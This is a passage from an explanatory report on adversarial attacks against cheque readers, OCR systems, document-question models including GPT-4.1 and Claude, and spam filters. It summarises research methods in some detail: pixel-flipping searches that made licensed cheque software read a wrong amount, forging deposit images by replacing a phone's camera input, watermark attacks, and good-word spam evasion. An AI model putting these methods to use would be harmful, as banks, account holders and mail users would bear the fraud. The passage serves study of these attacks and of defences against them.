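of cheques. Even then, the comparison fails only if both programs arrive at the same wrong sum. In a three-digit amount, there are 27 ways to change a single digit. If each program makes one such error and all 27 are equally likely, they agree on a wrong sum about once in 270,000 cheques. The price of this protection is that the two readings differ on about 2 cheques in 100, and somebody has to look at those.

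In practice, errors in the two fields are not fully independent, because a blurred photograph can spoil both. An attacker can also deliberately tamper with both, but would then have to make a word reader report "nine hundred" while a person still sees "one hundred", and the false sum would have to match the one in figures exactly. Altering only the figures targets the weaker of the two amounts, because the words prevail when they conflict, according to Choi and colleagues.

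### When one model reads both amounts

The calculation above assumes that each reader works without the other's result. A multimodal model given the whole cheque may use the amount in words to guess the amount in figures, or the reverse. Choi and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both 2025 models that their makers have since superseded.

Choi and colleagues selected 243 cheques from a public collection of US, Singaporean and Indian formats. The dataset records two different amounts for 124 of these, which they call the strict subset. It records only one amount for the other 119, and they treated the missing amount as zero, although it may well be written on the cheque. A model that read every cheque in the strict subset correctly would never return two equal amounts, so they counted how often each model did.

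| What the model could see | Cheques | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cheque | 243 | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Whole cheque | 124 (strict) | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Figures blacked out when reading the figures | 243 | 73.7% | 49.0% |
| Figures blacked out when reading the figures | 124 (strict) | 71.0% | 52.4% |
| Words blacked out when reading the words | 243 | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Only the figures box when reading the figures | 243 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

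When the whole cheque was visible, the models returned the same amount for the words and the figures on about one cheque in twenty. The rate was 4% to 6% on two further collections of Indian cheques, which had 598 mismatched amounts between them. It rose sharply when Choi and colleagues covered the figures with a black box and still asked the models for them, but covering the words made almost no difference.

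A model may give equal answers without copying one amount from the other. It may have returned zero for both, and the black box may also have changed how the model behaved. Still, the contrast between hiding the figures and hiding the words is hard to explain if the model reads each field separately. The last row of the table suggests that cutting out the box with the figures and having the model read it on its own is a simple precaution. Cropping is not always reliable, though. When the model instead read the words from a crop and the figures from the whole cheque, the rate was 16.0% for GPT-4.1 and 15.2% for Claude.

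Nobody was attacking the models in these tests. In some cases where the whole cheque was visible, the figures were hard to read because the writer had used a European-style 7, reduced a 7 to a single stroke, or pressed so heavily that the digits ran together. A payee could create such ambiguity on purpose, but would not obviously gain from it. If the model fills in unclear figures from the words, it reports the sum the bank should pay anyway. To inflate a cheque, a payee would need the model to carry a misread figure over into the words, and the tests with the words hidden give little sign of that. The more likely danger is that a model hides a mismatch between the words and figures that would have exposed an ordinary forgery.

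The models' own confidence ratings did not help much. In separate runs, Choi and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's average rating for the figures was 94.9 on the 55 cheques where it returned equal amounts, compared with 83.7 over all 243. Claude's average was lower on the cheques where it returned equal amounts, at 65.2 against 75.9 overall. Choi and colleagues then accepted only readings with a confidence of at least 90%, as a bank with a threshold might. This lowered the accuracy of the accepted readings instead of raising it, from 67.9% to 63.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 38.3% to 35.4% for Claude.

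Azure OCR's confidence scores were far more useful. In its two runs, the same threshold raised accuracy from 92.2% to 98.6% and from 93.0% to 95.9%, but left about 40% of the cheques for someone else to read. No one yet knows whether those scores would identify the cheques on which a model wrongly reports equal amounts.

Choi and colleagues also showed the models a picture of a table with ten worked examples. With these examples, the share of cheques on which the model read both amounts correctly rose 9.1 percentage points from 64.6% for GPT-4.1, and 11.5 points from 41.2% for Claude. False agreement became rarer for Claude but more common for GPT-4.1. The accuracy figures come from cheques chosen because their recorded amounts conflict or are incomplete, so they do not measure how well either model reads ordinary cheques.

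### After the bank has accepted the amount

Most cheques then go to another bank. Of the 9.2 billion cheques that US banks processed in 2024, 7.1 billion passed between two banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*. The paying bank takes the money from the cheque writer's account and can run its own checks.

Business customers can use a service called Positive Pay. The company sends its bank a daily record of the cheques it has issued, and the bank compares each incoming cheque with that record. A cheque issued for 100 that arrives as one for 900 will not match. Gjomemo and colleagues cite a survey of 5,700 companies in which 23% did without the service because of its cost. Private customers have to compare their statements with their own notes, and many never do. Banks also limit how much an individual can pay in by phone, which caps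 the loss but does not prevent the fraud.

An adversarial cheque is easier for the account holder to dispute than a forged one, because people can still read the true sum in the bank's own image of it, which proves the account holder right. The deposit also identifies the payee's account, so the thief's best hope is to withdraw the money before anyone examines the cheque.

### How thieves steal money with cheques

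Much cheque fraud begins with stolen mail. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms. FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* (2024) covers 15,417 reports from 27 February to 31 August 2023, totalling more than $688 million. That sum includes failed attempts and may count some transactions twice. The median amount per report was $14,215.

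FinCEN manually reviewed the reports and found that thieves had altered about 44% of the stolen cheques before depositing them, used another 26% as templates for counterfeits, and fraudulently signed 20%. The simplest alterations involve crossing out a name or covering it with correction fluid. In "washing", which takes more skill, the thief removes the ink with chemicals and writes in new details. Counterfeiting can multiply the loss because thieves can use the account details from one stolen cheque to make many false ones.

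Thieves changed the payee's name more often than the amount. In the adversarial scenario, the attacker is already the payee and gains only the difference between the true sum and the misread one. Someone who washes a stolen cheque can take the full amount, and can also write in a larger one. The thief may need an account in a suitable name, and FinCEN describes people opening such accounts online with false or stolen identities. Many thieves preferred to deposit at cash machines or by phone, which let them avoid bank staff. With a phone deposit, nobody at the receiving bank handles the paper.

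Phone deposits also make it easy to pay in the same cheque twice. Because customers keep the paper, a dishonest customer can photograph the cheque for one bank and then take it to another. The Federal Reserve offers banks a service called Duplicate Check Notification.

Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) is based on a survey of about 400 financial institutions in late 2025. Attempted cheque fraud had affected 63% of them, and only debit card fraud had affected more. Counterfeit cheques were increasing at 32% of institutions and washed cheques at 21%. None of the eight types of cheque fraud in the survey involved making software misread a genuine amount. Respondents recommended measures including Positive Pay, manual review, closer monitoring of new accounts, and AI systems that examine cheque images for signs of alteration. An AI system of this kind is another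 classifier that an adversarial mark would have to get past, and it is designed to notice odd marks.

Criminals study how banks detect fraud. *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) reports that a Florida ring drilled its recruits in avoiding bank alerts. *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions* (Pape, 2026) describes another case, in which a federal indictment quotes the texts used to get deposits past fraud controls. Neither account's summary of the methods mentions adversarial marks.

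Estimates of total losses from cheque fraud vary widely. The American Bankers Association, an industry group, estimated from a survey of 151 institutions that attempted cheque fraud came to $15.1 billion in 2018. Banks stopped $13.8 billion of this, or 91%, according to the ABA Banking Journal, which leaves losses of about $1.3 billion. *Today's Payments Fraud Landscape*, published on the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement website, repeats an outside estimate that US institutions lost $33.6 billion in 2025, about 26 times as much. The same source gives a growth rate of 28% over two years, much too slow to explain the gap, so the two estimates probably count different things. The higher figure is a poor basis for judging how much a new kind of attack could add to losses.

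According to FinCEN, banks and other financial institutions typically cover losses from cheque fraud, though the fraud can also affect customers' savings and business accounts. A bank therefore risks its own money when it decides how many cheques its clerks should review.

Cheques are becoming rarer. The US central bank counted 42.6 billion in 2000, more than four times the 2024 total, according to its request for public comment in the Federal Register (2025). Over the same period, their share of non-cash payments fell from 59% to 4%. Cheques made up only 2.5% of consumer payments in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Innovations in Payments Acceptance Play Out in Consumer Check Use* (2025). In its request, the central bank asked whether it should invest in its ageing cheque services, simplify them or substantially wind them down. Cheques are still worth stealing, however, because their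 average value rose from $945 in 2000 to $2,653 in 2024, when they moved $24.45 trillion in total.

### Forging the picture instead of the paper

Gjomemo and colleagues showed that a thief with some technical skill can alter a cheque without using chemicals or fooling the classifier. They modified the software of an Android phone so that a banking app received an image from a file instead of from the camera. They then photographed a cheque, changed both amounts in the image, and submitted the altered version through the app.

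They did this with the writer's own handwriting. Their program separated the ink from the background, filled the gaps with colours from the surrounding paper, and let the user rearrange the characters. From a cheque that contained "six", "ty" and "seven", for instance, it could assemble "seventy six" and put matching figures in the box. The program changed 0.43% of the pixels on average, and an attack took about ten minutes. Special paper and inks that reveal tampering could not expose the changes, because the program altered only the image of the cheque.

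Gjomemo and colleagues submitted one forged image to each of three banks, using small sums and accounts that belonged to the same person. All three cleared within a business day, and the banks acknowledged the problem when told about it. Larger deposits might not have cleared, and banks may have improved their detection since 2014. One possible defence the researchers discuss is to have secure hardware in the phone sign each photograph, so that the bank can detect changes. Positive Pay or a careful account holder could still catch the false amount later.

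An attacker who controls the image of a cheque can set each pixel exactly, which they can't do with pen and ink. They could use this to add an adversarial pattern, and researchers have made commercial cheque software misread amounts by altering images. But an attacker who can convincingly rewrite the amount in both figures and words has little reason to add such a pattern. The software reads the forged amount correctly, the figures match the words, and a clerk who opens the image sees an ordinary cheque.

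## Attacks on systems that read text and cheques

A scanner or camera may disturb the pixels of an attacked digit enough to undo the attack. If so, the cheque scenario fails at its second premise, that the attacker can make the change to the real object. Graese and colleagues raised and tested this objection in 2016.

### What survives a scanner

The researchers printed an image, scanned it and imitated the resulting changes in software. Their program moved each digit one pixel to the right, added a little noise, blurred the result, and trimmed the image to 27 by 27 pixels before enlarging it back to 28 by 28. They ran it on 10,000 ordinary test digits and two sets of 10,000 attacked digits, one made with the fast gradient sign method and the other with a variant that changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Every attacked digit had fooled the network before this processing. The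 table gives the share of digits that the network read correctly afterwards.

| Processing | Ordinary digits | Gradient sign attack | Proportional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Trim and enlarge | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
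| Combined reading of five trimmed versions | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
| Conversion to black and white | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

The imitation scan undid most of the attacks, but the network still misread 20% of one set and 29% of the other, compared with 2% of ordinary digits after the same treatment. Converting the images to black and white left under 1% misread. Cheque software commonly makes this conversion, and Graese and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not a problem for cheques.

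However, the attacks in this test were weak. For the gradient sign set, the attacker increased the change to each digit only until the network gave a wrong answer, which left the digit so close to the boundary between two answers that a small disturbance could push it back. Neither set was designed to survive a scanner or to work in black and white.

Graese and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument does not cover people who supply the image themselves, such as someone changing the amount deposited into their own bank account. Gjomemo and colleagues had shown two years earlier that phone deposits make this possible.

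### Attacks on printed text

Optical character recognition (OCR) systems turn pictures of text into characters. Many now read a whole line at once instead of cutting it into characters, and use the neighbouring characters as context. A change that makes such a system read one letter as another in one word may therefore have no effect in a different word, so the attacker has to work out the changes for the whole line.

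In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a widely used free reader of this kind, with full knowledge of its internals. They took 120 English words and tried to make Tesseract read each one as its opposite, for instance "hire" as "fire". In most of the 16 fonts they tried, this worked for more than 90% of the words. They also altered an image of an email so that Tesseract read a different date, time and name. A program that checks whether a text makes sense might detect a word that doesn't fit its sentence, but it is unlikely to detect a wrong number.

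They then tried to make an attack that would survive printing and scanning. They designed the change to work at several image sizes and to make Tesseract output the wrong word with high confidence. Tesseract read one word, printed on A4 paper and scanned back in, as "inferiority". The change was about five times as large as in the purely digital attacks and made the word look dirty. Attacks of this strength usually failed because Tesseract rejects images that are too noisy. The change has to be large enough to survive the scanner but small enough for the program to accept. The altered images also failed against other OCR programs, one of which converts each pixel to black or white and so removes nearly all of the change.

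Larger changes can be hidden where people expect to see marks. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, put them inside a watermark or along the edges of the printed characters, where they looked like a printing defect. They attacked a Chinese text reader whose internals they knew, and chose a wrong reading for each of 158 lines of text. The reader gave the chosen text for 60.8% of the lines when the changes stayed inside the watermark, and for 87.3% when they followed the edges. In a demonstration, it also misread all the revenue figures on a page from a company's annual report. Tesseract returned the chosen text for only about 19% of the same altered lines.

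A payee who added a watermark to someone else's cheque would almost certainly attract attention, but small changes to the edges of pen strokes are easy to overlook because those edges are always a little rough.

### Flipping pixels in black and white

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on systems that round each pixel to black or white, which Graese and colleagues had considered safe. Rounding removes faint changes, so the attacker can only flip a pixel completely, and a black dot on white paper is easy to see.

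The attacker therefore has to choose which few pixels to flip. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose 7 pixels out of 784. The attack builds up the set one pixel at a time instead. It flips a single pixel, submits the image, notes the score of the correct answer, and flips the pixel back. After trying all the candidates, it keeps the flip that lowered the score the most. It then starts again from the new image and stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the number of flips reaches a limit. The gain from flipping pixel $p$ is

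$$g_p = F_y(x) - F_y(x^{(p)}),$$

where $F_y$ is the score of the correct answer $y$, $x$ is the current image and $x^{(p)}$ is the same image with pixel $p$ flipped. Suppose a 4 currently scores 0.90 as a 4. Flipping one pixel lowers the score to 0.88, flipping another lowers it to 0.70, and flipping a third raises it to 0.93. The attack keeps the second flip, which has a gain of 0.20. Flips that raise the score are common. For one printed word that Balkanski and colleagues examined closely, most flips made the correct reading more certain, so flipping pixels at random would have achieved little.

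This method requires no knowledge of the classifier's internals, but it does require scores, because a single flip rarely changes the final answer.

Without restrictions, the method leaves isolated specks on the paper. Balkanski and colleagues therefore flipped only pixels at the edge of a stroke, those with at least one neighbour of the opposite colour among the eight around them. Each flip makes the stroke slightly thicker or thinner, as a real pen might. With this restriction, the attack usually needs a few more flips, but they are much harder to notice. It also has fewer pixels to test. To save further queries, it first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large gain in the previous round.

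They tested the method on MNIST digits converted to black and white, using a network that read 99% of such digits correctly. With at most 7 flips, the unrestricted version made the network misread 80% of the images, and the version limited to edges did almost as well. Any wrong digit counted as a success. Converting images to black and white had stopped nearly all the attacks in the 2016 experiment, but only because those attacks relied on shades of grey.

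The method worked about as well on handwritten numbers of two to eight digits from real Uruguayan cheques. For these, Balkanski and colleagues trained a reader accurate enough to have won a 2014 competition on the same data. They also tested the attack on Tesseract using 100 printed four-letter words. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract output a different English word.

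### Classifiers that resist large changes

Balkanski and colleagues also proved that no attack of this kind can guarantee success within a reasonable number of flips, because some classifiers resist very large changes. For images with $d$ pixels and $m$ classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d \ln m}}{2}$$

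flips. For images of MNIST size and ten classes, this comes to about 166 of the 784 pixels.

The proof gives each class a random pattern of black and white pixels, and the classifier picks the class whose pattern agrees with the image at the most pixels. Two random patterns differ at about half their pixels, so an image identical to one pattern needs many pixel flips before another pattern fits it equally well. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message after some of its bits have changed, use the same principle.

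Such a classifier resists changes to the image but can't read text, and its patterns look like television static. The guarantee also covers only one image per class. A second theorem covers randomly chosen images, but its classifier has only two classes and essentially checks whether more than half of the pixels are 1. Changing its answer takes at least $\sqrt{d}/8$ pixel flips on average, which is 3.5 for an image of MNIST size.

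A bank's software has to sort images by what a person wrote, and some digits differ by only a short stroke. The theorems limit what an attacker can guarantee in advance about an unknown classifier, but they don't protect a classifier that has learned to read handwriting, as the experiments with a few flips show.

### Making two readers agree on the wrong sum

For their main test, Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-processing software from companies that supply major US banks. This software uses separate models to read the amount in figures and the amount in words, so the attack had to make both models output the same wrong amount with enough confidence to avoid the cheque being flagged.

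Choosing that sum is difficult. Each model returns scores only for its few most likely amounts, and on an unaltered cheque the two lists may have nothing in common except the true amount. The attack deals with this in three stages:

1. It flips pixels in both fields to lower the score of the true amount, so that other amounts appear in the lists.
2. It compares the two scores of each wrong amount and picks the amount whose lower score is the highest.
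3. It continues flipping pixels in each field, now to raise the score of that amount.

Suppose that, after the first stage, 901 scores 0.20 in the figures but only 0.01 in the words, while 701 scores 0.10 and 0.06. The attack picks 701 because its lower score, 0.06, is higher than 901's lower score, 0.01. The choice depends on the two models' scores, so the attacker has little control over the amount the software reads. In one published example, the software read a cheque for \$401 as one for \$701, with at least 80% confidence in both fields. In others it read \$562 as \$862, \$72 as \$92, and \$2 as \$3.

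The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). An attempt counted as a success if both models read the same wrong sum, whether higher or lower than the true one. A thief who accepted only higher sums might therefore succeed less often. Still, ordinary misreadings would very rarely lead both models to the same wrong sum.

Balkanski and colleagues called a successful attack "high confidence" if both models gave the wrong sum a confidence of at least 50%. They report this for 76.5% of the 19 successes, but 14 out of 19 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%. The figure matches 13 out of 17, so the calculation may have left out two successes. In any case, the attack produced a high-confidence wrong sum on roughly one cheque in eight.

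| Field | Average pixels flipped | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in figures | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 |

Among the high-confidence successes, attacking both fields took an average of more than 10,000 queries and about 27 flipped pixels in an image 1,000 pixels wide. The amount in words took over five times as many queries as the amount in figures.

### From licensed software to a bank deposit

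This is much stronger evidence for the first premise than any result on MNIST, because the attack fooled the kind of software that banks use, including its comparison of the two amounts. The comparison did help, since the same method had succeeded on nearly every individual digit but failed on more than four cheques in five.

The other premises have weaker support. Balkanski and colleagues had their own copy of the software, which reported its confidence after every query. They say that access to such systems is limited and that each query is expensive. A customer can't submit 10,000 versions of a cheque to a bank. But an insider at a bank or a supplier, or someone who managed to buy a licence, could run the whole search in private and deposit only the final version. Even then, the bank might use different software or another version of the same product, and Balkanski and colleagues did not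 test whether a cheque that fooled one system would fool another.

They also gave black-and-white images directly to the software. On a cheque 15 centimetres wide, each pixel covers about 0.15 millimetres of paper. They suggest replacing the camera input of an Android phone with an image file instead of printing changes that small. This avoids the scanner, but the banking app may still compress the image, and the bank's server may resize it before converting it to black and white. Any of these steps could alter the edge pixels the attack depends on.

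Balkanski and colleagues tested only how the software read the cheque, and they report no deposit. At a bank, a clerk or the account holder could still look at the image and see a cheque for \$401. The test therefore does not fully support their claim to have found "a powerful method to perform financial fraud".

All six authors were affiliated with Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI security, and so had a commercial interest in the threat. Their measurements may still be right, but others would find them hard to check because the paper does not name the cheque software.

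### Models that answer questions about documents

Some newer systems take a picture of a whole document and a question about it, and write an answer. A company might use one to find the amount due on every invoice it receives. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, with 1,000 real invoices. They knew the models' internals and the exact question. An outsider might be able to guess the question if a company asks the same one about every invoice.

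They used projected gradient descent, the repeated gradient attack described earlier, and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. When they aimed for one particular answer to one question, they got it almost every time from Pix2Struct and just under 80% of the time from Donut. They then confined the changes to a small square in the corner of the page, where a stamp or logo might be, and allowed larger changes there. The success rate stayed close to 100% for Pix2Struct but fell below 20% for Donut.

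Pintore and colleagues warn that such an invoice could lead an AI agent to make an unwanted payment, though they did not test an agent. In the single-question attack, they tried to produce the answer "No Answer". They expect the method to work for any text, including an amount of money, but a specific false amount could be harder to produce than "No Answer". Controlling several answers at once was harder, and the attack on Donut almost never succeeded with two questions. A fraudulent payment may well need both a false amount and a false account number.

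It's also unclear how often a thief would need this attack, because someone who sends an invoice can just write a higher amount on it. A hidden change helps only if a person approves the visible amount and the software then pays a different one.

More recent models are vulnerable too. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, repeated the word "confidential" across a page and altered only the pixels inside its letters, which covered about 8% of the page. Their attack used the internals of the part of the model that processes images, but did not require the question. Of the questions they had answered correctly on the clean pages, Qwen2.5-VL got 96.81% wrong and InternVL2.5 got 71.93% wrong. With an ordinary watermark in the same place, the figures were 4.01% and 8.90%. Fifteen volunteers rated the altered pages fully readable about 98% of the time, compared with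 99% for clean pages.

This attack produces wrong answers that the attacker does not choose. It could disrupt a company's document processing, but a thief would gain little from a random misreading, particularly if the error sent the document to a clerk. Han and colleagues traced many of the errors in a third system to an early step, in which the software locates the text and decides what kind of content each region holds. Once they restored the correct layout, the software could extract most of the text from the attacked page, which showed that the damage had come largely from this step and not from misreading individual characters.

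All these attacks on document models used the models' internals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR without its internals or scores. Their attack received only the text that the model produced, as a customer of an online service would. It repeatedly changed all the pixels slightly in random directions, measured how much the text differed each time, and used these measurements to estimate which changes would do the most damage.

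The attack used at most 181 queries per page. Sun and colleagues set a strict standard for success, that the new text be at most 5% similar to the original. None of the nine pages in their trial met it. On a separate demonstration page, the model fell into a loop, and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. Their attempts to make the model write a phrase of their choice all failed. They describe the work as a pilot, and more queries might produce better results. The attack on cheques used more than 50 times as many queries and also had the software's scores to guide it.

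### Defences for text readers

The simplest defence is to clean up the image before reading it. Chen and Xu tried several standard filters against their own attacks. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the success rate of the watermark attack from 60.8% to 46.2% and of the edge attack from 87.3% to 56.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, brought both rates below 3%, but it blurred the characters so badly that the reader got nearly every line wrong. A bank that used such a filter would prevent the misreading the attacker chose, but would have to send most cheques to clerks.

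Adversarial training, the standard defence for digit networks, is harder to apply to text. A digit has ten possible labels, but a line of text can be almost any string of characters. Song and Shmatikov point out that this makes it hard to assemble a representative set of attacked examples. Two words can also look very similar and have opposite meanings, so a text-recognition system can't ignore every small difference between images.

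In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that needs no attacked examples and leaves the text reader unchanged. It passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained to arrange the compressed images in the same overall pattern of clusters and loops as the originals. The researchers reason that small adversarial changes do not affect this pattern, so the rebuilt image should not contain them.

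The defence was tested on five text readers against a later version of the watermark attack. Without the defence, the readers produced the attacker's chosen text for 99% to 100% of the images. With it, the rate fell to 44% for the best-protected reader and 88% for the least protected. This is an improvement, but an attacker would still have a good chance of success.

Their tests with the gradient sign method and projected gradient descent on MNIST are less informative, because the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01, compared with the usual 0.3. The undefended network already scored about 97% against them, so the defence had almost no room to improve the result.

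Attacks that took the defence into account did much better. Kumar and colleagues tried these only on single characters. One replaced the parts of the defence that block the gradient with an approximation, and succeeded on 81% of MNIST digits. Another averaged its gradient over random changes to the image, and succeeded on 9%. Combining the two methods gave 37%, although a well-tuned combination should do at least as well as the better method. An attacker can choose the method, so the defence is only as good as its result against the strongest one.

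## Evading spam and phishing filters

Spammers write their own messages and can test them with little effort, so the first three premises, that the attacker can fool the model, change the real object and get enough access, are much easier to meet for spam than for cheques.

### How a filter adds up words

Many filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. In training, the program counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It then gives a new message with the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the score

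$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legit})}.$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each other term is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. A word that appears in 3% of spam messages and 5% of legitimate ones has a weight of log 0.6, or about −0.5. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently, which lets the program add up their weights.

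Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 0, and a spam message scores +4, meaning the odds that it is spam are about 55 to 1. If the spammer adds ten words worth −0.5 each, the score falls to −1 and the filter delivers the message with its sales pitch unchanged. The linear digit reader described earlier fails in the same way. A cautious filter that blocks only messages at least 90% likely to be spam is even easier to fool, because its threshold is about 2.2 and four added words are enough.

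Paul Graham, a programmer who helped to popularise these filters, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that a spammer trying to evade them can only add more good words or use fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. He had argued a year earlier that the added words would have to be especially innocent, such as the names of a recipient's friends or terms from their work, and that a spammer has no way of knowing these. That argument is good for a filter trained on one person's mail but much weaker for a large provider that trains one filter on everybody's mail, because the same good words then work on every account.

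### The first experiments

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a free spam filter he had written. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reports that when he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by including a remote image in each message. The recipient's mail program fetched the image from the sender's server when it displayed the message, and a second filter learned from these fetches which words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered.

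Such an attack fails if the mail program doesn't fetch the image. Atwood points out in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that an update to Windows XP made Outlook Express block images from unknown senders by default.

In 2004, Wittel and Wu got spam past the SpamBayes filter by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones, but the same attack failed against the CRM-114 filter. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information (details of a message's sender and route), which most filters also use as evidence.

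These are evasion attacks, though Graham-Cumming calls them "poisoning". He also tried real poisoning on a filter that retrained itself on every message. He sent it 341,700 extra spam messages, each with one meaningless word, but this got only 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the filter and the spammer as two players in a game. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one point for each word added or replaced, so changing more than 20 words was not worthwhile. The filter lost one point for each spam message it delivered and, in the mildest version, ten for each legitimate message it blocked. The test data came from a linguistics mailing list and included 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages.

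| What the spammer did | Spam missed by an ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expected the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The second filter takes into account that a spam message may arrive in disguise. If $A(x)$ is the cheapest successful disguise for a spam message $x$, or $x$ itself if no disguise is needed or worth its cost, then the probability of seeing a message $x'$ as spam is

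$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

A message looks suspicious if it falls just below the threshold because of the very words a spammer would choose. The filter that checks for such messages blocked no legitimate messages in the added-words test, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the original filter completely, finds the best disguise and doesn't know that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues continued the added-words game for several rounds, it did not settle. Words that spammers had used became evidence of spam, spammers stopped using them, and the words became good again.

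### Good words for a large provider

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on a much larger scale in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail service had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

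| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Made it worse | Made it worse |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 words | 845 to 2,110 words |
| Words much more common in ordinary text than in spam | 112 to 257 words | 149 to 735 words |
| First good words found by querying the filter | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
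| Best words found by querying the filter | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Random words backfired because many spammers were already adding them. Choosing words by comparing public collections of ordinary text and spam worked far better and required no access to the filter. The ranges in the table reflect the different collections Lowd and Meek tried. The best collection for fooling the first filter was the worst for fooling the second.

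In the attacks with queries, the attacker first found a message so close to the filter's threshold that a single word could change the verdict. The attacker then added other words to that message, one at a time, to learn which ones the filter counted as good. This could take many test messages, and how many are practical depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million people, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

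The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to fool by querying. It gave a few words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed few others. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail in these tests, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. A real provider could not accept that rate, but lowering it would not have helped against the attack, since the filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%.

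The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They added good words to the spam in half of their test data, retrained the filters on those messages, correctly labelled, and tested them on the other half. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. Afterwards, the filters blocked about as much as they had without any attack. This was adversarial training, years before anyone applied it to digit networks. With retraining, a known list of good words soon loses its value, but a spammer can look for a new one. Lowd and Meek said they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

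### Spam in pictures

From 2004, spammers also began to put their advertisements in pictures. A filter that examined only text found none of the usual spam words, and spammers often added some innocent text to lower the score further. By the end of 2006, more than half of all spam was image spam.

Filter makers responded with OCR and with digital fingerprints that identified copies of a known picture. Spammers then distorted the letters and varied the pictures. Their task was easier than that of the attackers who tried to make OCR software read a particular wrong word, because they only had to make the text unreadable. If a filter can't read a picture and has no other evidence against the message, the message goes to the inbox, whereas a cheque that software can't read goes to a clerk.

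Researchers therefore looked for signs of spam that a program could detect without reading the text, such as the number of colours and the area covered by text. Some programs searched for the distortion, since few honest senders make their text hard to read. Image spam declined from mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008. Better detection probably contributed, and so did the size of the pictures, which limited how fast a spammer could send messages. Image spam returned briefly at the end of 2011, when it reached 8% of all spam.

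### Misspellings and neural filters

A neural filter turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers and combines these lists in several layers. The effect of a word can then depend on the words around it, so an innocent word no longer shifts the filter's score by a fixed amount each time a spammer adds it. Spammers still try this, and Google (2023) named "keyword stuffing" among the tricks that people use against its text classifiers, along with invisible characters and homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o".

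Misspellings and look-alike characters exploit the way many neural filters turn text into numbers, which is by looking up words or word fragments in a table. A person can still read a word with a wrong letter, but the filter may not find it in the table, or may split it into fragments unrelated to its meaning.

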